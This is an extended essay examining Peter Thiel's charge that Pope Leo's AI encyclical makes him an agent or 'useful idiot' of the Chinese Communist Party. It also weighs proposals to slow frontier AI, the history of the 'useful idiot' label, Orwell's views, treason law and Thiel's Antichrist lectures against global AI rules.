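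OpenAI made its own proposal at the end of the month. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed the proposal alongside Amodei's law under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

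### Objections to a joint slowdown

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made an argument much like Thiel's four days after Amodei's first essay, and agreed with Trump that winning the race is important. The objection is strong against the part of the plan that only democracies would follow, especially if China can get around the chip restrictions. It is much weaker against limits that China would also have to accept.

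David Sacks, who had also attacked the encyclical, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic could afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor could, and a leading company has something to gain if everyone agrees to slow down. But the speed limit would mainly restrict the few companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the plan could still be good for the country.

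Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei, but whereas Sacks fears too many rules, Karpf seems to want stronger ones from outside the industry. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is close to Leo's worry about private power, and it is a reason for governments to set the limits.

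China's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Its commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Beijing had good reason to be annoyed, since Amodei wanted it to cooperate on safety while Washington cut off its chips. The chip restrictions that make it safer for the United States to slow down first also give China less reason to join in. Amodei could reply that the restrictions give Washington something to trade, but in November he still wanted Washington to keep them in place. The two governments have still managed some cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

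Verification may be the hardest part. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, because both are hard to hide on a large scale. They would have more trouble finding out what a laboratory was doing with the chips, or whether its engineers had found a way to train a better model on the same number. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. These two American companies both want to slow down and still can't agree on what to measure. The American and Chinese governments will probably find it harder to agree, and each would also have to let the other's inspectors into laboratories that do military work.

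## Whether helping a government by accident makes someone its agent

If Thiel's first four premises are true, Americans heed the pope, China's leaders don't, and American AI falls behind as a result. Leo would then have helped the Chinese Communist Party. To conclude that Leo is in effect working for the party, Thiel also needs his fifth premise, that whoever helps the party in effect works for it.

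People don't normally call someone an agent for helping by accident. If a builder forgets to lock a customer's back door and a burglar walks in, the builder has helped the burglar and may owe the customer a lot of money. But people wouldn't say the builder was working for the burglar unless the two had an arrangement, or at least the builder had wanted the burglary to happen.

### Five kinds of helper

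A recruited agent has agreed to work for a foreign government and takes instructions from it, usually through its intelligence service. The motive may be money, conviction or fear of blackmail. Someone who does this is still an agent even if the reports they send back are worthless.

An agent of influence tries to change opinion or policy instead of stealing secrets. For example, a newspaper columnist might take a foreign government's guidance on what to write while readers think the opinions are the columnist's own. Deception is essential to the role. The Reagan Library's *Special Report No. 110*, an American government paper on Soviet methods, lists agents of influence among "deceptive techniques", along with forgeries and front groups.

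An unwitting agent advances another party's aims without knowing it. In intelligence work, someone else usually does know, such as a spy who might befriend a talkative official and ask harmless-sounding questions for years. A U.S. Senate committee's 1976 glossary of intelligence terms covers such people by defining an informant as someone who provides information "wittingly or unwittingly". The Daily Beast's *Revealed* uses "unwitting agent" similarly in discussing whether Russian spies had exploited an academic's habit of exaggerating his own importance.

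"Useful idiot" is an insult, so people use it loosely, but it usually implies that the Communists are encouraging or exploiting someone's good intentions.

Finally, some people's acts happen to benefit a government. If American power companies are slow to build new lines and Chinese AI companies gain from the delay, the power companies have helped China without anyone in Beijing doing anything.

| Kind of helper | Knows about the help? | Wants to help? | Does the government direct or use them? | Must the help have an effect? |
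|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Yes | Usually, if only for pay | Directs them | No |
| Agent of influence | Usually | Usually | Directs them or coordinates with them | No |
| Unwitting agent | No | No | Uses them on purpose | Not always |
| Useful idiot | No | May like the cause without seeing where it leads | Usually encourages or exploits them | Yes, at least a little |
| Accidental helper | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes |

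Taken literally, Thiel's Aspen phrases "Chinese communist agent" and "working for the Chinese Communists" belong in the first two rows, but his argument belongs in the last because it rests only on the encyclical's possible effects. In Berlin he settled on "useful idiot", which is closer to his argument but still suggests that the party is using the pope. Chinese researchers did praise the parts of the letter that suit China, but only after Leo had published it, and there is no sign that anyone in Beijing encouraged him to write it.

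The last column is a problem for Thiel. Someone can be a spy even if the operation fails, but a person who helps a government by accident must have actually helped it. So the weaker Thiel makes his accusation, the more he needs to show that the encyclical has benefited China, which he hasn't done.

It is conceivable that Leo is an agent of influence, which would be a more serious accusation. The Vatican needs Beijing's goodwill to appoint bishops in China, so China has something to bargain with. Evidence that Chinese officials had asked for the letter, or for changes to it, would support the accusation, but Thiel has offered none.

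### Where "useful idiot" comes from

The phrase "useful idiot" is older than communism in Russia. Word Histories' *‘useful idiot’* (2021) traces it to an 1864 article in a London magazine about Émile Ollivier, a French opposition politician. Ollivier had voted for a government bill on workers' associations, and his allies called him a traitor. A voter then wrote to Ollivier that he could no longer support him, which gave Ollivier the excuse he wanted to publish a defence. The magazine called the voter one of those "useful idiots" whom every constituency supplies. Nobody had manipulated the voter. He accidentally helped the politician he was attacking, which is very close to what Thiel seems to mean.

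The Cold War meaning was narrower. In 1946 Bogdan Raditsa, a Croatian journalist who had escaped from Yugoslavia, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Communists there had a phrase, which he translated as "useful innocents," for sincere democrats who agreed to work with them. He said he had been one. The Communists had brought several parties into a People's Front, taken over its positions of power one by one, and held an election with a single list of candidates.

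The English phrase "useful idiot" caught on through Italian politics two years later. In April 1948 Mario Scelba, the Christian Democrat interior minister, called the Socialist leader Pietro Nenni the "No. 1 useful idiot" helping the Communists to control Italy. Nenni was then campaigning with the Communists for an election. That June a rival socialist newspaper predicted that the Communists would soon tell their useful idiots to merge with them or get out.

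Raditsa and Nenni had both joined Communists in a political alliance, but Leo has no such alliance with the Chinese Communist Party over AI. Thiel's argument was about the encyclical, but the label would better fit the Vatican's 2018 agreement with Beijing on bishops. There the Church is cooperating with a Communist government, and critics think the government is getting the better of it.

People often credit Lenin with the phrase "useful idiot", probably wrongly. He died in 1924, and researchers have found nobody attributing it to him until decades later. O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, traced the attribution to a book that the journalist Frank Gibney published around 1960. A colleague later found what appears to be an earlier example in a 1951 book about Italy. O'Toole (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, thought it promising because it suggested that writers on Italian politics had reassigned the phrase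 to Lenin, but thought it still needed checking. According to Popik, in *Useful Idiot*, a Library of Congress librarian searched Lenin's published works in 1987 and could not find the phrase. Lenin might have said it in conversation, but there is no good reason to think so.

In a Partisan Review (1985) interview, an émigré identified as LK, apparently the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, said that Soviet leaders divided politically active Westerners into enemies, reliable agents and useful idiots. He said they respected strong enemies, but flattered the useful idiots who visited Moscow while holding them in contempt, "and rightly so". He distinguished agents from useful idiots, as Thiel eventually did in Berlin.

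### Real agents and mistaken suspicions

Cold War anticommunists had good reason to worry about hidden Soviet influence. In *Disinformation*, a statement to a Senate committee, the political scientist Roy Godson (2017) estimated that in its final years the Soviet Union had about 15,000 people working on what it called active measures, a mix of open and secret methods for influencing other countries. It spent several billion dollars' worth of hard currency on them each year. It also ran front groups, which looked independent and appealed to people who cared about subjects such as labour, peace or religion.

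The World Peace Council was the largest of these groups. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, helped fund it and recruited agents to sit on its administrative bodies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The council's ordinary supporters may have wanted only peace. But the claim that Moscow was directing the organization was about money and appointments, which an investigator could hope to trace.

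What people say can also show that a government is directing them. Godson recalls that Communist parties and front groups worked against the Nazis in the 1930s until Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939. They then turned on "capitalist liberals", and changed sides again when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Sincere opponents of fascism would have had no reason to stop opposing it for almost two years.

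Leo's record shows nothing like this. A Vatican body joined a call for AI regulation in 2020, some years before China became a prominent advocate of global AI governance. The encyclical also contains things no Chinese official would have wanted. The Washington Examiner article by a guest at the launch quotes Leo's warning that "neither the individual nor the family should be subsumed by the State", and treats the letter as an alternative to the Chinese party's way of governing technology. It is simpler to suppose that Leo believes such lines than that he included them as cover, since popes have written similar things about the state for more than a century.

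The anticommunists also made serious mistakes. Godson, who takes Soviet influence seriously, says that Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited public concern in the early 1950s and exaggerated the danger. Real spies existed, but that didn't make any particular teacher or screenwriter more likely to be one.

In the 1980s similar suspicions fell on the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons together. A White House aide's folder from late 1981, held by the Reagan Library, is titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. It was reasonable for the government to look into this, given what Moscow was spending. But in a mutual freeze each side stops only if the other does, so an American could support it without trusting Moscow, provided that inspectors could check what the Soviets were doing.

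The conservative activist Howard Phillips later called Reagan himself a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda" when he concluded a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. By then people could apply the term to almost anyone who made an agreement with Moscow, even a president who had spent much of his career opposing communism.

### Orwell's argument and his second thoughts

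The best-known version of Thiel's inference comes from the English writer George Orwell, a strongly anti-Communist socialist. In *War and Pacifism* (1942), he wrote, "Pacifism is objectively pro-Fascist. This is elementary common sense." He meant that anyone who obstructs one side's war effort automatically helps the other, whatever their feelings. He added that nobody could really stay outside such a war, and mocked pacifists for thinking they could while eating food that British sailors had risked their lives to deliver.

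One of the pacifists, D. S. Savage, had objected that by this reasoning a German pacifist would be "objectively pro-British". Orwell agreed, and said that this was why Germany did not permit pacifism at home but encouraged it in Britain. He argued that pacifist propaganda could work only in countries with some freedom of speech, so it helped the dictatorships. Thiel's argument about the encyclical is very similar. In both arguments, a moral appeal addressed to everyone reaches only the people who are free to act on it, and their enemies benefit.

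The situations differ in two ways. Britain was at war and could hardly weaken itself without helping Germany, whereas the United States and China could both gain by avoiding an AI that neither can control. The pacifists also wanted Britain to stop fighting whether or not Germany did, but Leo asks every country for restraint. He doesn't say, though, what the others should do if one refuses.

Savage also replied, in *Pacifism and the War* (Savage, Woodcock and colleagues, 1942), that fascism was not limited to one nation and that Britain could develop it too, for example by curtailing individual liberties. Leo might similarly argue that a country could win the AI race and still end up with the concentrated power he fears. Savage's argument was a poor guide to stopping the German army, but it may work better for AI, where the dangers at home and abroad come from much the same technology.

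Orwell had himself defended people against this sort of accusation. In Spain he had fought in the militia of the POUM, a small Marxist party that opposed Stalin. Later in the same reply to the pacifists, in Partisan Review's *War and Pacifism* (1942), he mentions that he defended the party's leaders as best he could when others accused them of pro-Fascist activities. He evidently didn't yet see the two accusations as alike.

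By 8 December 1944 he had changed his mind about the argument. In a column for the London weekly *Tribune*, which Student Activism (2010) reprints, he described people who say that only "objective" actions matter, not motives. He admitted that he had said this about pacifists "more than once", and now called it dishonest. He had noticed that people who argue this way often change the charge partway through. In his example, someone accuses the Trotskyists of being Hitler's conscious agents. When others point out that this is unlikely, the accuser says instead that criticizing the Soviet Union helps Hitler. Once people accept that, the accuser usually returns to the charge of deliberate treachery.

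Thiel moved from "agent" to "in effect", explicitly dropped the charge of treachery, and has not returned to it. But many newspapers implied something like that charge by removing "inadvertently" from their headlines.

Orwell also objected on practical grounds that people who ignore motives become worse at predicting what others will do. He imagined a German agent asking for military secrets from a pacifist whose job gives access to them. A pacifist who secretly supports the Nazis will hand them over, but one who simply hates war will not, even though the two had looked the same "objectively" until then.

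The same test applies to the pope. Suppose China took the lead in AI and the United States began to ask for global limits. Someone working for the Chinese Communist Party would find reasons to stop calling for regulation, but Leo would presumably continue, and American officials might be glad that he did.

### Applying the rule to other people

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to slow AI down before China agrees to do the same. If Thiel's fifth premise is true and such a plan would help China, then Amodei in effect works for the Chinese Communist Party. He would also be far more useful to it than Leo, because he can slow a leading AI company himself. Yet he wants to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and Beijing has attacked his plan. Thiel's own venture firm has invested in Anthropic, so the same reasoning implies that Thiel has financed someone who works for the party,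 which he would surely and rightly deny.

A company that sells advanced chips to China is a harder case. It knowingly takes Chinese customers' money, and its chips help China more directly than a papal letter could. In a limited sense, it does work for its buyers. But most critics would accuse it of greed or recklessness rather than loyalty to the Communist Party. The company might answer that its sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and so weaken China in the long run. If allegiance depended only on effects, the company's allegiance would depend on whether that forecast was correct.

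If an American engineer truthfully revealed that an army's AI system often picks the wrong targets, Chinese broadcasters would love the story. Orwell (1944) discussed a similar case in *As I Please*, six months before his column on motives. He called the phrase "playing into the hands of" a charm for silencing uncomfortable truths. He accepted that the charge was often correct, since it is hard to attack one side in a dispute without helping the other for a while. He said that if he wrote truthfully about London's slums, he might hear it repeated on Nazi radio a week later, and asked whether he was therefore supposed to pretend there were no slums.

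Keeping quiet can also do harm. Orwell recalled that left-wing newspapers in the Spanish Civil War had avoided discussing the conflict between Communists and Anarchists on their own side, so as not to give their enemies material. He thought this had weakened their cause, because important lessons went unlearned. Likewise, if the engineer said nothing, the army would keep a system that doesn't work. So a warning that pleases an enemy at first can still hurt that enemy later.

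Thiel has also given foreign propagandists material. At Aspen, he suggested that a leading American AI company could rig the 2028 election, and a Chinese official might quote him to show that American democracy is failing. He may have sincerely thought that Americans needed to hear it. If so, he has the same defence as the engineer and the pope.

### Whether people answer for foreseeable effects

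Thiel's best defence begins with the fact that people are responsible for more than they intend. A driver who speeds past a school is still to blame if he only wanted to get home. Leo knows how little power he has in China, and he writes in the encyclical that international cooperation is in crisis, so he could have foreseen that some Americans might adopt limits while China refused them. On this view, "working for the Communists" is a colourful way of saying that Leo should have thought harder about who would listen.

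American treason law supports this defence, but only in part. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had met two German saboteurs in New York. The court said the law assumes people intend the "natural consequences" of their acts that someone with their knowledge would reasonably expect, so helping an enemy can be evidence of wanting to help.

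But the court also held that treason requires both aid to the enemy and adherence to the enemy, which means siding with it. The court gave examples of people who might aid the enemy without siding with it, including strikers in defence plants and anyone who makes "a speech critical of the government". However much the enemy gains, they are not traitors unless they intend to betray their country. Carelessness is not enough. Two years later, in *Haupt v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a father who had helped his son, a German saboteur, to buy a car. It again treated whether his acts had helped the enemy and why he did them as separate questions.

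Thiel didn't accuse Leo of treason, and a remark on a stage doesn't have to meet a court's standards. But the distinction between helping a government and working for it is still useful, because Thiel's fifth premise treats the two as the same. If they were, showing that Leo helped China would also show that he worked for it.

The harm Thiel predicts would also be an indirect result of Leo's call for regulation. Congress would first have to pass a law that restrains only the United States and delays its companies long enough to matter. Leo might then deserve a little of the blame, but most of it would belong to the legislators, who would know much more about the law and about China's response.

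Anyone who counts foreseeable harms should count foreseeable benefits too. Better testing might prevent a serious accident, in America or elsewhere. Some of Leo's demands could also hurt the Chinese Communist Party. He condemns "new forms of slavery", including dangerous and illegal labour in mining. CSIS argues that the party has built a system that profits from exploitative labour, and suggests that Congress speed up rules for tracing critical minerals. An American law based on Leo's condemnation would put pressure on China's suppliers. Thiel would have to weigh such effects against any slowdown in AI before saying that the encyclical helps the party overall.

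Thiel could also say that the line was partly a joke, and the laughter at Aspen suggests that the audience took it as one. A joke like this depends on everyone knowing that the pope is not a Chinese agent. That excuses the word "agent" fairly well, at least for the people in the room, but not the reasoning, which Thiel repeated in Berlin. According to Hale, he conceded there that "maybe it was too harsh" but made the point anyway.

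If Thiel dropped the insult "agent", his criticism would be that Leo asks for restraint without telling Americans what to do if China refuses. That is a fair complaint, and Leo could answer it by saying which of his demands he thinks a country should meet alone. He could answer the charge of being an agent only by defending his loyalty.

### The scholars' objections

Three scholars who study Catholicism criticized the remark in National Catholic Reporter in July. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, saw in it a Cold War mentality, more intense than before, in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy". This describes the fifth premise well. Orwell applied the same reasoning to pacifists in 1942, quoting the Gospel saying "he that is not with me is against me". The Gospels also contain roughly the opposite saying, that whoever is not against us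 is for us, which may be a better rule for a technology race that has not become a war.

David Gibson of Fordham University thought the idea of limits on what he wants so offends Thiel's libertarianism that Thiel chose "the most overbearing, underhanded analogy he can find", a sinister spy helping an oppressive state. Gibson may be right, given Thiel's long hostility to regulation. But he is guessing at Thiel's motives, and Thiel's argument could be sound whatever they are.

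Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University made the most useful objection. He accepted that Thiel, as a Protestant, owes the pope no obedience, but said that Thiel's criticisms "should be rooted in a reasonable assessment of Leo's actions". Thiel could meet that standard by quoting one of Leo's demands and explaining how it would slow an American company, but he did neither in the remarks that reporters quoted from Aspen and Berlin.

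Rober also traced Thiel's religious ideas to the anticommunist rhetoric of the mid-twentieth century. That rhetoric had strong support among Catholics, so Thiel is using an old Catholic suspicion against a pope. Francis and Leo have since turned Catholic politics against authoritarians of every kind, and Rober argued that Thiel's ideas now come across as scapegoating the left to "smooth the way for right-wing authoritarians". Here Rober comes close to Thiel's own mistake. Thiel's ideas may well help such people, but that alone doesn't show that he wants to help them.

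## Thiel's religious case against global AI rules

Thiel's second objection to regulating AI doesn't depend on China, and he was making it before Leo published the encyclical. He thinks the Antichrist may come to power as a world government that promises to protect people from AI or some other catastrophe. On this view, rules that bind every country are dangerous even if they don't reduce the American lead.

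### From San Francisco to Rome

The best-documented version of Thiel's argument comes from the four private lectures he gave in San Francisco in autumn 2025, because journalists obtained recordings. He partly shares the fear that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI could do terrible damage, and he reasons that no country can remove such dangers alone. In an interview quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, he called "one-world governance" "the default political solution". He argues that someone who wants total power can talk constantly about catastrophe and offer to prevent it. Thiel finds support in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that destruction will come just when people are saying "peace and safety".

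Thiel describes the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", whereas in an earlier century a mad scientist might have taken over the world, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist": the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, interprets the legionnaires as people who unknowingly serve the Antichrist by helping to build institutions that a tyrant could use. Thiel later made a similar argument about the pope serving the Chinese Communist Party.

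According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities in several Christian denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with conventional belief. He may be right, but that doesn't settle whether global controls on AI could lead to tyranny.

Global AI rules could lead to a bad world government, and this is a reasonable worry even for people who don't believe in the Antichrist. People who live under a bad national government can sometimes leave, and they can see that people in other countries live better. Under a bad world government, they would have nowhere to go and no other country to compare with their own, and if it used AI to watch them, it might last a very long time. The theology adds a reason to expect this outcome, but it is a poor guide to which safety measures would cause it. Even if the Antichrist would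 certainly promise safety, nearly all promises of safety come from other people.

Reason reports that Thiel called America both "ground zero of the one-world state" and the centre of resistance to it. He calls this resistance the *katechon*, a Greek word for whatever holds the Antichrist back. He also complained about tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance, and said it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

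Thiel also feared "caesaropapism", the fusion of religious and political power under one ruler, so he worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would quarrel more often. These remarks are firmer evidence than the newsletter's account of his private advice to Vance, because Reason had the recordings. They also show that Thiel wanted less papal influence in Washington well before the encyclical.

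Thiel gave more talks in Paris in January 2026, where he described a choice between a one-world state and an Armageddon-style collapse, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on reports in *Le Monde* and *Politico*. His Rome lectures in March were closed to the press, so reporters mostly summarized what he had said elsewhere. Lamb noted that Thiel's Antichrist need not be a person and could be a system of global government, while the Holy See has repeatedly called for stronger global institutions such as the United Nations. Thiel and the Holy See therefore already disagreed about world government when he arrived in Rome.

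### "The Pope and the Antichrist"

Thiel has since said that he talked in Rome about Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013. He and his friend Sam Wolfe published that material in July as *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, a conservative religious magazine. The essay has almost nothing to do with AI, which is strange after the news coverage. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people, and doesn't mention Leo or regulation.

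Thiel argues in the essay that Benedict "believed he was living in the end times" and mostly kept quiet about it. He begins with Benedict's early book on Bonaventure, a medieval theologian who thought that Christians should watch for the end even though they could not know its date. Thiel then cites later hints, which become plainer after Benedict's resignation. In 2015, for example, Benedict wrote to a Slovak politician that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding".

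Reports disagree about whom Thiel accuses in the essay. National Catholic Reporter wrote that he treats Pope Francis and the liberal Swiss theologian Hans Küng alike as potential Antichrist figures. Catholic Outlook said he leaves the question about Francis open. Thiel calls Francis "one possibility" and mentions a medieval prophecy that the Antichrist would succeed a virtuous pope. He asks whether Benedict believed Francis was the Antichrist, then answers, "Tempting as this theory is, Benedict suspected somebody else," referring to Küng.

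The essay does not say that Francis was the Antichrist, or even that Benedict thought so. But Thiel chose to raise the idea, and by calling it "tempting" he still partly insinuates it. Thiel also does not say in his own voice that Küng was the Antichrist. Küng died in 2021, and Thiel admits that the idea of an Antichrist "scribbling away in a university somewhere" now seems silly.

The evidence about Küng is weak. It relies on a story published in 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian with an honorary doctorate from the University of Tübingen. Benedict mentioned the doctorate at least twice, and Küng taught at Tübingen for decades. But Solovyov chose the university before Küng was born, and Benedict had taught there too, so Benedict may just have enjoyed the coincidence.

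Thiel's better evidence concerns Küng's "World Ethos", a project to find moral principles that all religions could share, which Küng hoped would bring peace between nations. The philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Benedict's, attacked the project, and Benedict once referred readers to that attack. This shows that Benedict disliked the project, but not that he thought Küng was the Antichrist.

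Readers disagreed about Thiel's portrayal of Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that the quotations prove Benedict believed the end was approaching. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands him. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, disputes a smaller point, Thiel's claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist.

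In an article published within a week of the essay, Lichtenberg writes that it portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes". That is a fair account of the lectures, but the essay contains no such portrait. Both express suspicion of anyone who offers the world peace and safety, and readers who know the lectures can easily read regulators into the essay.

More seriously, Thiel leaves out that Benedict's 2009 encyclical, *Caritas in Veritate*, called for a "true world political authority" to manage the economy, disarmament, the environment and other matters. Benedict wanted law to limit this authority and local bodies to keep their own responsibilities. Still, Thiel presents him as a prophet who warned of the Antichrist, and the institution Benedict asked for sounds a good deal like the one Thiel fears.

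### The Nashville lectures

Thiel gave the series again in Nashville, on four Mondays from 28 September to 19 October 2026. In the first two lectures he attacked the pope's motives for taking up AI. According to Tuddenham, who relied on recordings that Politico had obtained, Thiel said that many people knew AI was unpopular and wanted to use this to "boost their own popularity", and he gave Barack Obama and the pope as examples. He added that Leo "needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and had settled on AI.

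Thiel's accusation in Nashville differs from the one about China. An unwitting agent or a useful idiot can mean well, but in Nashville Thiel described Leo as a calculating man who says what the public wants to hear to protect his institution. He had called Leo a useful idiot in the Berlin interview less than two weeks earlier. Both descriptions could be true, since a cynic can help China without noticing, but then Leo would not be the innocent that "useful idiot" suggests.

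Thiel's claim about Leo's motive also needs its own evidence, and he is not reported to have given any. The abuse scandals are real, and the Church has often handled them terribly. But Leo told the cardinals two days after his election that AI was one reason he chose his name, and the Vatican had already been working on the subject for years. Surveys also found him well liked before the encyclical came out, so he had little need of a popular cause. This doesn't rule out a wish to draw attention away from the scandals, but it makes the simpler explanation, that he thinks AI matters, more likely.

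Thiel's charge that Leo is an opportunist also weakens his China argument, in which Leo is an important cause of American regulation. If Leo took up AI because Americans already disliked it, he was following public opinion more than leading it, and American lawmakers would have felt the same pressure without him.

In the later lectures Thiel apparently tried to say who the Antichrist might be. VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, thought he had made his speculations more concrete and systematic but was "hedging his bets". Motycka wrote in the local paper, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, that Thiel had still not given an answer after some six hours of political, economic and religious history.

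### Whether the two arguments fit together

Thiel assumes that international rules would fail to bind Beijing when he talks about China, but he fears rules that bind everyone when he talks about the Antichrist. The two arguments therefore lead to different conclusions about most of the possible results of a call for regulation.

| What happens | Judged by the China argument | Judged by the Antichrist argument |
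|---|---|---|
| The United States limits its AI alone | Bad, because China gains | A small danger, unless it is a first step towards global control |
| China signs a treaty and cheats | Bad, for the same reason | A smaller danger, because the treaty is weak |
| China signs and complies, and the two countries inspect each other | No objection | Depends on how much power the inspectors have |
| A world authority enforces the same rules on everyone | No objection, if China really is bound | The worst outcome |

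Thiel's claim that AI regulation helps China is compatible with his religious case against global rules. He could argue that such rules would either fail and leave China ahead, or work and produce a world government. His lectures already have this structure, since he has long described a narrow path between Armageddon and the Antichrist.

For this combined argument to hold however likely a treaty is to bind China, Thiel must show that both a failed treaty and a successful one would be worse than none. Suppose a treaty has a probability *p* of binding China. Let *F* be the harm if it fails and the United States falls behind, *G* the harm if it works, and *R* the harm of having no treaty, including any risk that the race produces an AI nobody can control. The treaty's expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* + *pG*. This is a weighted average of *F* and *G*, so it exceeds *R* for every value of *p* only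 if both *F* and *G* exceed *R*.

The second claim is much harder to defend, because most successful treaties don't create a government. Under Reagan's missile treaty with Gorbachev, each side let the other's inspectors in, and both remained independent countries. The United States was able to withdraw from that treaty in 2019, and being able to leave is a large part of the difference between a treaty and a world state.

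Thiel could answer that AI needs far more intrusive inspection than missiles do. If people could build a dangerous model on ordinary office computers, an effective treaty might require monitoring those offices, and an agency able to do that in every country would be frightening. If building one takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. The Antichrist argument therefore gets stronger as powerful AI gets cheaper to build, and so does the China argument, because cheating becomes easier. A supporter of a treaty would add that this is a reason to agree on one while the data centres are still few and large.

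Thiel's response to a Chinese offer to accept AI rules would show which argument matters more to him. If Beijing signed a treaty and let American inspectors into its data centres, he could no longer complain that Leo slows only one side. Under his Antichrist argument, however, such a treaty might be deeply alarming. If he still opposed it, then China was never his main reason for opposing global rules.

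The arguments also conflict over what happens if the United States wins. Thiel wants America ahead of China, yet he considers America the most likely seat of a one-world state. A country far enough ahead in AI to dominate every other could become that state without signing any treaty. Anyone who takes the San Francisco lectures seriously should therefore worry about an overwhelming American victory as well as a Chinese one, and might even want a strong rival to survive. In the same lectures, though, Thiel spoke warmly of a Cold War anticommunism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". That attitude makes the China argument easy to accept, but it is odd to rely on the CIA methods he praised as a defence against unaccountable power.

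### What theologians make of it

Most of the theologians who responded object to how confidently Thiel uses obscure texts. The *katechon*, or restraining force, comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, but a theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that the letter never explains what the force is. The word appears only twice in the Bible. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro told the French journal Le Grand Continent that Thiel treats it like an entry ticket to a start-up, while theologians handle it with care. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* similarly criticizes him for setting out such ideas "as though on a chessboard".

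Genealogies of Modernity objects that the same letter calls the enemy a man of lawlessness, while Thiel's Antichrist brings an excess of law. Thiel could reply that a ruler who answers to nobody can issue thousands of rules and still be lawless himself. But then the danger comes from the ruler's lack of accountability much more than from the number of rules.

Paolo Benanti, the priest who advises the Vatican on technology, called Thiel's thought an "American heresy" in an essay whose subtitle asked whether he should burn at the stake. *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (Patheos, 2026) leaves open whether the subtitle was a joke. Thiel evidently noticed it, since he mentions in *First Things* that a priest who had missed his talk had wondered about burning him, though for a political heresy "against the liberal consensus".

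Massimo Faggioli called the First Things essay "extreme". He thinks Thiel sincerely believes that these are the end times and a time for war, not peace. Daniel Rober thinks Thiel wants a Church that makes exclusive claims to truth and lets the end of the world come from outside, rather than trying to "usher in a better world for everyone". If that is right, Thiel would object to *Magnifica Humanitas* even if it never mentioned AI, because the purpose of a social encyclical is to try to improve the world.

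Wolfgang Palaver's criticism carries particular weight because he has known Thiel for 30 years and still argues with him regularly. Palaver, a Catholic theologian at Innsbruck, wrote papers in the 1990s on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who served the Nazis and was strongly interested in the *katechon*. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* finds Palaver's influence in nearly everything Thiel has said on the subject. Palaver also helped arrange a confidential meeting in 2025 at which Thiel gave four lectures to about twenty Innsbruck theologians. *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, published on the hostile blog The Nerd Reich, says that Thiel flopped.

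Palaver knows the texts at least as well as Thiel and draws almost the opposite political conclusion. The Vienna Festival, which invited the two men to debate in public, describes Palaver as calling for a "world authority with effective means". In a June interview reported in Kathpress' *Theologe Palaver*, he said that Thiel hopes to solve the world's great problems through technology and so sees anything that slows it as a great danger. On his account, Thiel's religious talks are meant to win over the many American evangelicals and conservative Catholics who distrust new technology.

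Palaver also defended the encyclical, a little over two weeks before Thiel spoke at Aspen. He called it very balanced and not at all hostile to technology, and thought Leo was trying to entice Silicon Valley into a discussion about limits. He hoped Thiel would see this on a second or third reading. He said Thiel listens to him, though Thiel sometimes argues back and looks for counterexamples. Thiel's remarks at Aspen and in Nashville suggest that he has not been persuaded.

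### An Antichrist who resembles a regulator

Some critics think the theology is too convenient. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist a "composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and Arc defines the figure as anyone who opposes people like Thiel. Thiel's defenders include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, whose *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* presents Thiel as a leading thinker of the age.

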